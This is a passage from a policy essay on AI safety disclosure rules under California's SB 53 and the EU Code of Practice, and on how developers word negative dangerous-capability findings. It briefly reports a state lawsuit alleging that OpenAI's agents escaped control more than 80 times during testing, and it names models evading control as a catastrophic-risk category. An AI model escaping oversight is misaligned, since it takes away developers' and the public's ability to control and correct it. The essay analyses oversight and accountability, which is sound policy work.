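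The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes many claims. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, commit certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. A false statement about novices using Heron to cut off a town's water would probably fall outside this definition, because the novices would be directing the attack. The statement might still be covered if it misrepresented how a large developer had applied its framework.

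When they release a new model, large developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, which they can do in a system card. AGORA's copy of the law contains no requirement to report sensitivity, elicitation or error ranges. A developer may redact material to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can and keep the original for five years, so an investigator could later compare a public claim with what the developer had removed.

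California's false-statement rule appears unchanged since the governor signed the law in September 2025, and the state doesn't appear to have penalised anyone under it by early December 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the law's disclosure and enforcement rules didn't cover the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI then asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Its request concerned monitoring and security, not how developers word their findings.

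California has instead challenged OpenAI's safety statements mainly through older laws. The attorney general sued the company in November 2026, and the caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

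These are allegations, and they concern assurances about safeguards more than test results. But the case could show how California courts treat a safety statement when the company's internal records contradict it. Those records may be hard to obtain, since the state says OpenAI has answered its subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

California still has to work out how detailed a developer's framework should be. A framework that specified what evidence the developer needs before it writes "does not meet the threshold" would make a misleading determination much easier to prove. Other states may face the same question, because New York and Illinois have followed California's approach, according to the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026).

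The EU's Code of Practice requires more evidence. Before putting a model on the market, a developer that has signed the Code's safety chapter must send the AI Office a *model report*. The developer must explain why it considers the risks acceptable, what safety margins it used, and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate its justification. For each relevant evaluation, it must also describe how it elicited and scored the model, compare the results with human baselines where this makes sense, and include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. These details would supply much of what Reed and colleagues found missing.

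The public may see much less than a regulator does. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which is based mainly on the Code, describes a hypothetical developer that updates its report when the risks materially change but publishes only summaries, and only as necessary. A regulator could therefore know that a negative finding is based on forty attempts, while the public reads only that the model is below the threshold.

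The Code's safety chapter appears unchanged since July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act duties it covers are mandatory. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying misleading information when it requests information. It doesn't appear to have issued such a fine yet.

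### Objections to stricter wording

Developers are justified in withholding a full set of questions about making a pathogen, because publishing it could help an attacker and the questions could end up in training data and ruin the test. But an attacker learns nothing useful from the number of trials, the grader's error rate or the fact that nobody tested novices. Reed and colleagues point out that readers would learn a lot about a private test from a single sample question, with parts redacted if necessary.

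Vishwarupe and colleagues compare confidential review of details that really are dangerous with the way researchers disclose software flaws to a small trusted group before announcing them. In *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, Samadi (2026) suggests giving partial credit for redacted evidence if the developer explains what it withheld and why, but little or none for evidence it never mentions. This seems fair, though readers would still have to trust the reviewers, and there are few qualified people who don't work with the companies.

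Trade secrets are harder to deal with because the tools and prompts that reveal a dangerous ability can also improve a product. A developer could disclose that it used repeated attempts and custom tools without publishing the tools. An outsider couldn't then reproduce the test, so the developer should either make a weaker claim or show the tools to a reviewer who has promised to keep them secret.

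The time needed to complete a negative finding depends on what is missing. Reporting the number of questions takes minutes, and Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that a full list of claims might take several hours. Measuring sensitivity can take weeks, and a good human baseline may take months. A company racing to release a model will object to that, with some justification if the danger is remote. But stricter wording doesn't require this work. Just as an auditor with a small budget can offer limited assurance, a developer with a small budget can write "we ran forty attempts and have not measured how often our test would miss this ability", as long as it doesn't imply more than that.

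A company's lawyers would probably object first that precise wording is legally risky, because a precise sentence is easier to prove false.

"The success rate is below 8%" can turn out to be wrong, but "we did not observe an attack" remains true even if an attack is observed later. A ban on false statements could therefore encourage developers to write vaguely or say nothing.

Commenters on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* debated this effect. One participant replied that developers already have reasons to avoid discussing catastrophic risk. Another accepted that the ban might add to those reasons, but thought it would still do more good than harm if the law also forced developers to give enough detail.

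A ban by itself makes vague wording safer for developers, but a duty to report the trials, the elicitation and the untested cases leaves much less room for it. California's good-faith exception also helps a careful developer, because a stated method and error range are evidence that a claim was reasonable at the time, even if it later proves wrong.
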